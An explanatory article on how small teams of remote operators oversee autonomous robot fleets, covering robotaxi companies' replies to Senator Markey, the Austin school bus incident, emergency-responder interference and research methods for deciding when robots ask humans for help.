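# Human Oversight and Remote Intervention for Large Fleets of Autonomous Robots

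## What remote oversight of a robot fleet is

Remote oversight of a robot fleet means that a small group of people, working from a distance, help a much larger number of robots that otherwise run on their own. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a University of California, Berkeley paper on sharing people among robots, lists Amazon, Nimble, Plus One, Waymo and Zoox as companies that work this way, some with self-driving taxis and some with warehouse machines. Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven developers of driverless vehicles in the United States in February 2026, and his office's subsequent report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, found that all seven rely on remote staff. The general term for these workers is "operator", though Zoox calls them "tacticians" and Waymo calls them "fleet response agents".

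A driverless taxi turns into a street where a road crew has set out cones but no sign. The car's software detects the cones but cannot tell which lane they close, so it sends a help request to a human operator. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes nearly this case. The software keeps processing the scene while it waits, since the obstruction may clear before anyone answers. The operator views live feeds from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, rewinds the feeds if the earlier part of the scene matters, and answers that the cones close the left lane. In a harder case, the operator can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path. The software checks the answer against its own sensor data and does the driving itself. If none of this works, the car stays where it is until a roadside crew retrieves it.

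Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of such situations without help, though the only evidence for this is the company's word.

### Fleets and swarms

Hoque and colleagues use "fleet" to mean a set of independent robots that run the same policy at the same time in separate surroundings. A policy is the rule that determines what a robot does based on what it senses, whether programmers wrote the rule or a machine learned it from data. Robots in a swarm, by contrast, must coordinate to reach a common goal, as when a group of drones divides up a field to search it. Two taxis in a fleet have no joint task, so if one sits in front of the cones for ten minutes, that doesn't change how the other drives across town.

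This independence makes it practical for robots to share operators, because a person can attend to one robot without keeping the others' plans in mind. But the robots also share a common policy, so if one taxi cannot interpret an odd row of cones, the next taxi to turn into the street will probably fail in the same way.

Hoque and colleagues describe a fleet of N robots and M operators, where M is much smaller than N and each operator can help only one robot at a time. Most of the difficulty in remote oversight comes from these assumptions, which also describe a control room fairly well.

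### Watching, advising and driving

Researchers usually divide the operator's work into monitoring, assistance and driving. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) defines remote monitoring as observing the vehicle's behaviour and system health in real time, with no means of taking over the driving. At the road closure, a monitoring operator would see the taxi stop but could do little to help it past the cones.

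The operator in the example provides remote assistance, which means giving the robot information, an approval or a suggested path while the robot still controls its own movement. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* lists four forms. In perception modification, the operator corrects how the software interprets the scene, for instance by marking an object as harmless. In collaborative path planning, the operator and the software work out a route together. In waypoint guidance, the operator sets points for the car to connect, and in trajectory guidance, the operator draws the path the car should follow.

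In remote driving, usually called teleoperation for other kinds of robot, the operator controls the motion directly. Most of the companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned avoid it. Tesla is the exception, and told his office that its operators can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Signal delay is one reason for caution, since a remote driver steers by a picture that is out of date. The Markey report cites research that puts the danger point for remote driving at a delay of 300 milliseconds, and adds that nobody has established an equivalent figure for remote assistance.

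The boundaries between these roles are not fully settled. An operator who presses an emergency stop overrides the car without advising or driving it, and *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) puts that action in a separate category. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) does not count monitoring as a separate role, because operators observe before or during assistance and driving.

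The British standards body was stricter. Its 2022 vocabulary defined remote driving as performing the driving task in real time. The April 2023 version, BSI (2023), also counts a person who watches the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention", even if that person never touches a control. Its definition of remote assistance excludes any such intervention. This is the most useful of the distinctions for thinking about fleets because it separates roles by whether safety depends on a person noticing something in time, and a person with that responsibility can hardly look after forty cars.

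Even so, advice can strongly affect what a car does. Industry guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, AVSC (2023), describes remote assistance as guidance without direct control of the vehicle, and every company told Markey's office that its cars would disregard dangerous advice. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, has looked into a case in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The car had relied on incorrect information from an operator who could not brake or steer it.

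### Who starts an intervention

An intervention is any operator action that changes what a robot does, from a one-click approval to a physical reset. In human-gated supervision, the operator watches the robot and decides when to step in. In robot-gated supervision, the robot's software sends a help request under preset conditions, such as when it rates a scene as highly unfamiliar.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons for preferring robot-initiated supervision. Continuous watching is a heavy burden and becomes impractical when a few people must cover many robots. People are also unreliable judges of when a robot needs help and when it is safe to hand control back. For example, an operator under person-initiated supervision has to spot the one taxi among twenty video windows that is about to misread some cones, while under robot-initiated supervision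 the operator deals with that taxi when its request arrives.

Waymo works in the second way. Its agents respond only to requests that the car's software initiates and do not continuously monitor any vehicle. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a popular comparison between these agents and aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from beginning to end.

This arrangement relies on the software to detect when it needs help. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, says he does not regard calls for assistance as a safety problem. He worries about the car that should have called but did not because it "is driving confused without realizing it". If a taxi wrongly classifies the closed lane as open with high confidence, it sends no request, and no operator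 is watching.

### When the robot has to stop

A car that gets no answer, or an answer its software cannot use, still has to end up somewhere safe. SAE J3016, the engineering document that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stopped state a vehicle should reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. At level 4, where the car drives itself within set limits and needs no human to take over, the automated system is responsible for reaching that state. Several companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars often do this when the connection is broken or slow, typically by pulling off to the side of the road.

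An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) uses three cases to consider whether a car that stops in a live traffic lane qualifies. If the driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, or a blizzard suddenly blocks a narrow road, stopping in the lane may be the best that any driver could do. If the car hits a deer and loses critical sensors, it may also have to stop in its lane, but only because the automated system can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear.

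The essay proposes separating the state a given system can reach from the state one should expect of a working system in the same vehicle on the same road, and counting the deer case as a failure. One reason is that if a minimal risk condition were whatever state the system can reach, every system would always achieve it. A level 3 car, which depends on a human to take over and may stop in its lane when nobody does, would then qualify as level 4.

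An autonomous taxi that stops in the lane beside traffic cones lowers its own risk of a crash but blocks the street until someone frees it. An operator can often do this remotely. When that fails, a field crew has to travel to the car and move it by hand.

Other robots get stranded too. In the *Fleet-DAgger* model, Hoque and colleagues distinguish a soft reset, which the robot performs alone, from a hard reset, which needs a person because the robot has broken down, fallen over or dropped what it was holding. A hard reset occupies that person for a set number of time steps, while every other action takes one. The difference must be larger on real streets, because a remote operator may answer a question about cones in seconds, but a crew has to travel across the city.

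### Where the idea came from

People directed machines from a distance decades before robotaxis existed. By 1965, laboratory experiments had shown that a signal delay makes a distant machine hard to steer, and the same problem then appeared on a real mission with the early Surveyor craft on the Moon. An operator who cannot see the result of a movement immediately has to move a little, wait, look and move again.

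Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped find a way around this. In a later chapter on robots in space, he credits the idea to work he published with William Ferrell in 1967. The operator sends goals and instructions, and a computer at the far end carries them out using its own sensors. They called this supervisory control, by analogy with a human supervisor who directs a subordinate. It helped even where there was no delay, because the machine could react faster than a distant person to avoid hitting or dropping something. Sheridan also notes in the chapter that one command station can supervise many such robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) applied the same approach to underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms.

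In *Automation*, Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. A robotaxi company spreads these across several groups. Engineers plan, program and learn from experience, operators diagnose and intervene, and where supervision is robot-initiated, the car does much of the monitoring. Sheridan and Ferrell's motive for supervisory control was to overcome delay, while a robotaxi company's is mainly to employ fewer people per car.

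### Why one operator serves many robots

Developers commonly start with a safety driver in each vehicle. A car that runs round the clock needs a driver for 168 hours a week. A full-time employee works about 40, so each car needs 4.2 drivers, not counting cover for illness and holidays, and a hundred cars need 420. If one remote operator can cover twenty cars, the same hundred need five operators on duty at a time, or 21 on the payroll.

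With M operators on duty, N vehicles running and an hourly labour cost of w, the labour in each vehicle-hour costs w × M/N. If w is $30, a figure chosen for illustration, a safety driver adds $30 to every hour of driving, an operator for twenty cars adds $1.50 and an operator for forty adds 75 cents. Nearly all of the saving is made by the time each operator covers twenty cars. But for a company with 3,000 cars running day and night, going from twenty to forty still saves close to $20 million a year, so there is still a reason to raise the ratio. Waymo, by its own count, had about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 in February 2026, which is already more than forty cars per agent. The formula leaves out field crews, whose work does not shrink just because each operator covers more cars.

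The same ratio determines how much of an operator's time each robot can have. At twenty cars per operator, the average car can use three minutes of help an hour, and at forty it can use ninety seconds. Frequent requests are therefore a possible concern for economies of scale, as Koopman said in AutoVision News. Outsiders cannot tell how close any company is to its limit, because all seven companies refused to give Senator Edward J. Markey's office their intervention rates. Requests also arrive unevenly, so a car may have to wait while its operator helps another.

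Operators are limited by attention as well as time. An operator with plenty of time can still miss a rare event on a screen, or misjudge the scene when a request comes from an unfamiliar street. Adding staff gives each operator fewer robots to look after but does not make anyone more alert through a long, quiet shift.

Staffing for the average workload also assumes that robots need help independently of one another, but robots that share software, a mobile network or a city often need it at the same time. Five operators may be enough for a hundred robotaxis that encounter oddly placed traffic cones one at a time, but far too few when all hundred stop at once. Robotaxis have already stopped in large numbers in San Francisco and Wuhan.

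## What happens when a robot asks for help

A help request usually begins with the robot slowing down or stopping, since a stationary robot can wait for an answer. The most detailed public accounts of what happens next come from the seven companies' replies to Senator Markey, dated February and March 2026. His office released them as one file, which opens with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Lawyers or policy staff signed six of the seven letters, which mostly describe how the systems are supposed to work. Most of what outsiders know about requests that went badly comes from investigators, city officials and reporters.

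### One request from start to finish

Motional, a robotaxi developer whose operators all work in Las Vegas, describes the steps in its letter. A car drives slowly into a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls. The software flags the situation as uncertain, stops the car and sends the operators a description of the scene and a proposed plan. An operator can approve the plan or suggest another path. If a queue fills the lane, for instance, the operator might propose two lane changes in a row to go round it. Just before moving, the car checks its surroundings again and stays where it is if it detects an object in its path, regardless of the operator's advice. As a further safeguard, Motional's cars typically still have a person on board to supervise, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

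Waymo's cars may ask for help earlier than this. Ryan McNamara, the company's head of operations, writes in Waymo's letter that a car may send a request as an extra check even when it could confidently proceed. The car usually settles the question before an agent replies. Waymo gives this as one reason for not publishing the number of requests, which would make the cars look more dependent on people than they are. That is a fair point about the raw number, but Markey also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's driving plan. That figure would not mislead in the same way, and Waymo withheld it too.

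When a Waymo car asks for help, the company's system looks for a free agent certified for that type of task. Tasks range in difficulty from checking whether the car is empty to finding a way around an obstacle. Tesla's operators watch a queue of requests and can connect to a car only when the company's software assigns it to them. Tesla's passengers can also ask for help and talk to the operator over an audio link. Zoox's operators can see and hear what the car does and view its planned actions. Motional's operators see only the outside of the car, since the company gives them no access to cabin cameras or microphones.

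At May Mobility, which works with transit agencies and ride-hailing companies, a car sometimes needs an operator's permission to carry out its plan. The car proposes a driving choice that may take it outside its pre-approved behaviour, and the operator approves it or suggests something else. The company gives no example in its letter, but a plausible one is crossing a solid line to get past a broken-down truck.

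The car still controls when it acts on the advice. In a video that Waymo's letter cites, an operator suggests a route, but the car waits because it has detected a cyclist about to enter the same space. Once the road clears, the car reverses to make room, then rejoins the road when the operator suggests it. May's software can also reject, adjust or delay a suggestion, and it blocks expired commands.

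Waymo says an agent answers a request in "a matter of seconds" on average. The agent then returns to a shared pool. If nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

Some requests disappear as the software improves. Motional reports that about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that better lane-changing and avoidance have since cut this to about 6 percent. Motional has not published the total number of interactions, so it is unclear how much operators' overall workload has fallen as the mix of requests has changed.

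Operators have more to do after a crash. Waymo aims to get a collision alert to its operators in about 100 milliseconds. Its Event Response Team, a senior group based entirely in the United States, then deals with the police, the passenger and the tow truck. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car braked but struck a student, causing minor injuries, and stopped in the traffic lane. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police.

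### Advice and remote driving in practice

Five of the seven companies allow remote staff only to advise a vehicle. Aurora's trucks have no function for remote steering, braking or acceleration, and May's operators have no access to such controls. Motional, Nuro and Zoox also rule out remote driving. Aurora argues that this improves security because if its own staff cannot steer a truck from a distance, an intruder who breaks into the system cannot either. But with advice alone, a vehicle that rejects every suggestion, or cannot find a way to carry one out, has to wait for someone to arrive in person.

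Tesla allows remote driving to avoid that wait. Its operators can first give advice or a new waypoint, move the car a short distance forwards or backwards, or reboot its systems. If all of this fails, they can take direct control, according to Tesla's letter. The car has to grant access, and the software first checks the connection quality and the vehicle's health. Tesla describes the speed limit for the handover inconsistently, as 2 miles per hour in one passage and a standstill in another.

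Tesla says remote driving is rare but gives no count. Its experience is also limited, since its robotaxi fleet had 59 vehicles in June 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026).

Waymo has a much narrower tool for a car that has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained member of the Event Response Team can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of traffic. Waymo's other agents, including everyone in the Philippines, cannot do this. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. Waymo does not count it as remote driving, and the operator cannot steer at will, but a remote person would still be causing a particular movement at a particular moment.

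The table combines the companies' letters with the delay figures that Markey's staff obtained by asking again. The delays are one-way.

| Company | The most an operator can do | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | No figure | No figure |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest a driving choice | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest a path | 300 ms from car to operator, 80 ms back | No figure |
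| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms | No figure |
| Tesla | Drive the car at up to 10 mph | No figure | No figure |
| Waymo | Give advice; the US response team can also move a stopped car at 2 mph | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad (medians) | No figure |
| Zoox | Give guidance or suggest a path | No figure | 333 ms |

Delay matters most for Tesla, because its operators may drive remotely, but Tesla is one of the two companies that supplied no delay figure.

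### Why delay matters more for driving

The figures in the table measure how long a signal takes to travel between car and operator. They do not include the time a person needs to look at the scene and respond. For every correction a remote driver makes, the picture has to travel to the control room, the driver has to react, and the command has to travel back.

Motional does not drive its cars remotely, but its delays can be used to estimate how far a car would travel before a remote driver's command reached it. The delays in the two directions add up to 380 milliseconds, and a driver might take another second to react. In that time a car covers about 18 metres at 30 miles per hour, about 6 metres at Tesla's limit of 10 miles per hour, and a little over 1 metre at 2 miles per hour. Low speed limits therefore remove much of the danger, but a car that travels 6 metres before responding can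 still hit someone who steps out from behind a parked van.

An adviser goes through the loop once, while the car is stationary or driving itself. If the adviser needs five seconds to work out which lane is closed, and the delay is the same in both directions, the car gets its answer after 5.3 seconds from one of Waymo's American centres and after 5.5 seconds from the Philippines. The car has to check the advice before using it because the road may change during those five seconds, but the extra fifth of a second makes very little difference.

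Markey's office takes a harder view, arguing that dangerous situations can develop within tenths of a second and that a slow link could leave an operator giving outdated guidance. But this could cause a crash only if the car depended on the operator to escape immediate danger. The companies insist that it does not, and Waymo leaves collision avoidance entirely to the car. A better reason to want the figures is that the worst delays can be much longer than typical ones. May's worst case is about four times its normal delay, and Waymo gave a median when asked about worst cases. A very slow connection should make a car that only receives advice pull over and wait, but with remote driving it may leave the car moving while its driver can't see the road.

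Waymo and the senator's office also disagree about how much distance affects the delay. Waymo says the network route matters much more than geography, because its two American centres have the same delay despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. The office replies that the overseas delay is two-thirds higher. There is some physical support for the office's view. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so covering the roughly 12,000 kilometres from the Philippines to the American Southwest would take about 60 milliseconds even on a perfectly direct cable, more than half of the extra 100 milliseconds. For remote advice, however, it makes little practical difference which explanation is right.

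### The school bus in Austin

An incident in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026, tested the companies' assurance that their vehicles would disregard unsafe advice. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a school bus that had stopped at about 7:55 a.m. to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction in clear daylight and was the first vehicle to stop.

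Three cars then drove past the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. A car behind it followed. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus crashed.

The senator's office wondered whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or was looking at an outdated picture. The first explanation is unlikely because the agent was in Michigan, one of Waymo's American sites. Delay is not a good explanation either, because the car had already stopped for the bus when it asked for help, and the stop arms were still out when it drove on. A picture a fraction of a second old should have shown much the same scene. The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent answered as they did. Koopman,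 in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

Waymo's promise is narrower than the general claim. In its letter, Waymo says it designs the car to refuse *path suggestions* that real-time conditions make unsafe. The car can check a suggested path against its own sensors, as it did with the cyclist. In Austin, however, the agent supplied a fact about the scene, and the path was presumably clear. Moving was illegal and dangerous because of what the lights and stop arms meant, which was what the car had asked about. It would have had little reason to ask if its software could have reliably recognised the answer as wrong.

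A car does not have to treat an operator's first answer as final. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its software estimates a 60 percent chance that a school bus's signals are active, and that operators get such questions wrong one time in a hundred. After a "No", there is still about a 1.5 percent chance that the signals are active. That might be acceptable if the question were whether a cardboard box is empty, but it is a high risk to take beside a school bus to save perhaps half a minute. A second "No" from an independent operator would lower the chance to about 0.015 percent, although two people looking at the same unclear video might make the same mistake. The car could also wait until the stop arms fold in. Waymo has not published how its software weighs an operator's answer against its own estimate, so it is unclear whether the software had a rule for when one answer is not enough.

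The Austin case disproves the broad claim that these cars ignore dangerous advice, but it doesn't show how often they follow it. Motional told Markey that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near miss. Waymo treated the same question as confidential, May pointed to a federal crash database, and Tesla did not answer it in its letter. Operators also don't explain every violation. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations, and federal regulators are examining whether Waymo's earlier software recall fixed the problem, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

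### When police and firefighters move the car

Remote operators cannot always free a stuck car. In August 2025 a fire closed part of Interstate 280 near Redwood City, California, and the police told drivers to leave by driving against the normal direction of traffic. A Waymo car could not do this even with remote assistance, so the company called 911 and asked for officers to drive it, according to Libero's *I robotaxi Waymo si bloccano, intervengono le forze dell'ordine*, which summarizes an investigation by the technology site TechCrunch. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), another summary of the investigation, reports that a highway patrol officer drove the car to a car park about 30 minutes after the call. TechCrunch found at least six cases in which police or firefighters had to move a Waymo.

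A case like Redwood City favours Tesla's approach. Software that checks every suggestion against the rules of the road may well reject one to drive the wrong way along a freeway, even on police orders, and an operator who can only advise cannot overrule it. A remote driver might have got the car out at 10 miles per hour, if the connection held and the car granted access.

Responders do not always lose much time. On March 1, 2026, a stopped Waymo got in the way of an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and a police officer moved the car. In Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026), a spokesperson for the ambulance service said the interference was brief and did not significantly affect patient care. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* gives a less reassuring account, in which the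 ambulance reversed out and took another route.

In Dallas, a Waymo blocked emergency crews for more than three minutes at the scene of a fatal gas explosion, partly because a remote worker was asking for an officer's identification, according to OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026). That entry is an AI-generated summary in an incident database, so its details should be treated with caution. A company has good reason to check who is asking before it hands over a car, because otherwise anyone claiming to be a police officer could take one, but at a fire the check uses up time that the crew needs.

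Waymo lets responders disengage the driving system and move the car themselves. The company told reporters that responders had asked for this option, and that it does not want their moving cars to become the default. But Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told a city hearing in March 2026 that her staff were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the cars. Futurism reports that during a power cut the previous December, police had to help clear Waymos from at least four intersections, and one city employee who called the company spent nearly an hour on hold. A responder who needs Waymo to move a car therefore depends on a separate phone queue, which may be as slow as the queue for the car's own requests.

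Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 first responders at over 150 agencies. Training can help them move a car faster, but city employees still have to do the work. Bilal Mahmood, a San Francisco supervisor, objected to this at the hearing, telling Waymo that it seemed to expect responders to keep doing roadside assistance with better training. A comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society says responders in San Francisco and Austin are effectively subsidising the development and operation of automated vehicles. Waymo has its own roadside teams and towing partners, but it has declined to say how often they go out, so outsiders can't work out what share of the retrievals public services handle.

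In a July 2026 letter to autonomous vehicle developers, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, called the inability to detect and respond to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that such scenes are rare edge cases. It gave the companies until the end of the month to present solutions, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*. The regulator was asking for cars that get out of the way by themselves. Faster operators would help, but a car that drives into a fire scene without recognising it may not request help until it is already blocking the road.

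### Robots other than cars

Other robots can follow the same sequence of stopping, asking and checking, but stopping causes much bigger problems for some than for others.

A warehouse arm that cannot decide how to pick up a parcel can hold still above the bin. An operator can look at a single image and mark the object or a place to grip it, and the arm can then plan its own movement. A delay of a second or two slows the line but endangers no one, as long as people stay out of the arm's reach. Wrong advice often causes a failed grip or a dropped parcel, and the arm can try again. If the arm drops something out of reach, a worker has to do a hard reset, but may be only a few steps away.

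Pavement delivery robots are slow and light, which makes remote driving more practical. At 4 miles per hour, with the same 380-millisecond delay and one-second reaction, a robot travels about two and a half metres before a correction takes effect. But a robot that stops to wait for an answer on a narrow pavement can force a wheelchair user into the road. One that stops halfway across a junction is in the path of cars, so it is better to ask before leaving the kerb.

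A drone in flight cannot wait indefinitely for help. One with several rotors can hover, but this drains the battery, and a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving forward. Every request therefore has a deadline, after which the drone needs a plan it can carry out alone, such as flying home or landing at a site chosen in advance. The operator may also have to consider other aircraft and the people below, which a forward-facing camera may not show.

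Household humanoids are harder than cars to help with advice alone. An operator can often help a car by suggesting a path or answering a yes-or-no question, but there may be no short instruction that would help a robot fold a shirt. The operator may have to control the arms and hands directly, which brings back the problem of delay, now with a robot that is touching things and may be close to people. A two-legged robot also cannot make itself safe by cutting its power, because it may fall over. It has to keep its balance, sit down or hold on to something while it waits. The cameras that the operator needs also show the inside of someone's home, so a privacy rule like Motional's, which lets operators see only the outside of the car, would block the view they need. However, the owner is often nearby and can help in person, for example by picking up something the robot has dropped.

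## How a robot decides to ask for help

A robot's software usually decides whether to ask for help by scoring the current situation and comparing the score with a threshold. The software can detect only the kinds of trouble that affect the score, and the threshold determines how often it alerts an operator. The published methods come mostly from research on robot arms and simulated robots. They should carry over to cars in principle, but their detection and error rates may not.

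### Written rules and disagreeing networks

The simplest trigger is a rule that an engineer writes by hand. A car might send a request when it has stood still for 20 seconds with no red light or queue ahead, and a warehouse arm might do so after three failed grips. Such rules are easy to write, and anyone can see why the robot sent a request. But they cover only the problems that the engineer foresaw, and they often act late, since the car has already blocked the lane for 20 seconds when it sends its request.

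A more general method is to train several neural networks to do the same job and check whether they agree. Each network starts from different random settings or learns from a different sample of the data. The networks tend to produce similar outputs in situations that resemble their training data and to diverge elsewhere, where training didn't push them towards a common answer. Suppose five networks output steering angles of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 degrees on a familiar street, and −10, 0, 1, 4 and 15 degrees beside a strange row of cones. The average is 2 degrees both times, but the variance (the average squared distance from the average) rises from 0.4 to 64.4.

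*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) uses the variance of the actions proposed by an ensemble of networks to decide when a learning robot should hand over to an expert. It builds on DAgger, a training method in which a novice policy controls the robot part of the time, an expert supplies the right action for each situation, and the novice then retrains on the enlarged data. EnsembleDAgger lets the novice act only if the variance, which the paper calls doubt, is no greater than a limit χ, and the squared distance between the networks' average action and the expert's action, called discrepancy, is no greater than a limit τ.

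In a simulated pendulum task, the researchers adjusted the limits so that each rule, used alone, let the novice act in an equally large set of situations. The doubt rule kept the novice close to situations in its training data, while the discrepancy rule also let it act in scattered places where its answer matched the expert's by chance. This result is convenient for fleets because the doubt rule needs only the networks, whereas calculating discrepancy requires the expert's answer, and a fleet has no expert watching each robot.

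In that paper, Menda and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. They note that it treats familiar situations as safe, which is wrong for tasks where even an expert has to pass close to danger every time, and that they had no procedure for choosing the limits.

### Risk in familiar situations

ThriftyDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues published in 2021, addresses both gaps. It keeps the variance across networks as a measure of novelty and adds a measure of risk. A separate network, Q, learns from past runs to estimate the chance that the robot will reach its goal from state s after taking action a, with a small discount for success that comes later. The risk is then

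Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a).

The robot asks for help if either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. In one test task, the robot had to thread a ring over a peg. A ring wedged against the side of the peg may be common in the training data, so the networks predict similar actions and novelty is low. But if few runs recover from that position, the estimated chance of success (Q) is also low, and the robot asks for help because of the risk.

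The user chooses a target rate for help requests, such as 1 percent of time steps. The software then sets the novelty threshold so that only the top 1 percent of novelty scores, across all the states the robot has visited, exceed it. It sets the risk threshold the same way. In the simulated peg task, novelty triggered a switch to the operator in 1.15 percent of steps and risk in 0.79 percent. Control returns to the robot only when its risk falls below a stricter threshold and its proposed action is close to the operator's, which prevents control from switching back and forth repeatedly.

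With both the novelty and risk measures, the trained robot finished 73 of 100 attempts without help, compared with 49 when the researchers removed either one. When the robot could ask for help, it finished all 20 attempts with both measures, 18 without the risk measure and 12 without the novelty measure.

A budget fixes how often the robot asks for help, regardless of how likely it is to fail, so an excellent policy and a terrible one would both ask in about 1 percent of steps. The budget also holds only for states the robot has already visited, so the first snowfall of the year could push a whole fleet over the threshold.

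### Thresholds with a stated error rate

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, works in the other direction. The user states an acceptable error rate, and the method finds the threshold from examples with known answers. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that use a language model to plan their next step. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

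1. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each a probability.
2. The researchers collect calibration scenes, typically 400, and label the correct option in each. The error score for a scene is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option.
3. They sort the N scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the acceptable error rate. With 400 scenes and an error rate of 15 percent, that is the 341st score. Call it q.
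4. In a new scene, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose q is 0.7, so the robot keeps options with a probability of 0.3 or more. Someone tells it to put the bowl in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4, the robot keeps both options and asks for help. If the model gives them 0.8 and 0.15, the robot keeps only the plastic bowl and goes ahead.

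The guarantee depends on how the error scores rank. If the new scene comes from the same source as the 400 calibration scenes, its score is equally likely to fall at any position among theirs. The correct option therefore passes the cutoff at least 85 percent of the time, even if the model's probabilities are badly off. The researchers made the cutoff slightly more conservative so that the guarantee would hold with 99 percent confidence for the particular set of scenes they had collected.

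In a test with a real arm that sorted toy food, KnowNo completed 74 percent of 50 trials, close to its target of 75 percent. The arm completed only 38 percent when it could not ask for help, but with KnowNo it asked at least once in 92 percent of trials. In a kitchen task with a target of 85 percent, replacing the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, raised the share of cases that needed help from 67 to 86 percent. The method compensates for a poor model by asking people for help more often. An attentive owner can manage that with one robot, but an operator responsible for twenty could not keep up with the requests.

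The guarantee also depends on conditions that a fleet may not meet. New scenes have to resemble the calibration scenes, the written description of the scene has to be accurate, and the person has to choose correctly. The Waymo agent in Austin who answered "No" about the school bus did not meet the last condition. The permitted 15 percent of errors can also include cases where the only option left after filtering is wrong, and the robot acts on it without asking anyone.

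### Detectors for robot foundation models

Since 2025, much of the research has moved to robot foundation models, large networks that can attempt many different tasks. The usual kind, a vision-language-action model, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SAFE* (2025) puts the success rate of such models at 80 to 90 percent on tasks from their training and 30 to 60 percent on new ones. Sampling many answers from such a large model at every step slows the robot down, so several recent detectors use signals the model already produces as it runs.

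*SAFE* feeds the numbers in the model's last internal layer to a small network, trained on past runs labeled as successes or failures, which turns them into a failure score. It can work on new tasks because, in the models examined, the internal numbers during failing runs fall in a similar region whatever the task. In simulation, the better version scored 78 on new tasks, on a scale where 100 means that every failed run gets a higher failure score than every successful run and 50 is no better than a coin toss. The probabilities that the models assign to their own outputs averaged only between 54 and 62. A robot that asked for help whenever its model's confidence was low would therefore have done little better than asking at random.

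The same paper also tested a real robot arm on 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. In the failed runs it shows, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. That is early enough to call someone to a stuck arm, but a similar alarm in a car could come after a crash.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid the need for examples of failure. One of their two signals is the distance between the model's current internal numbers, f, and those from its training data, using the squared Mahalanobis distance:

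D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here μ is the average in the training data and Σ describes how the numbers vary together. With a single number, the score is the square of how many standard deviations the reading is from the average, so a reading 6 units away when the standard deviation is 2 scores 9. The other signal is whether successive plans agree. The robot plans a sequence of movements, carries out the first few and plans again, and the detector compares the two plans where they overlap. The alarm sounds if either signal passes its threshold.

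The two signals catch different failures. Seligmann and colleagues ran six real tasks about 80 times per robot model and scored the detectors on a scale that reaches 1 when a detector ranks every failure above every success. With one robot model, plan agreement scored 0.97 and distance 0.78 on a task with cups, but on a drawer task plan agreement scored 0.83 and distance 0.90. Combining the signals scored above 0.9 on both tasks with that model, but only 0.63 on the cups and 0.68 on the drawer with a different one.

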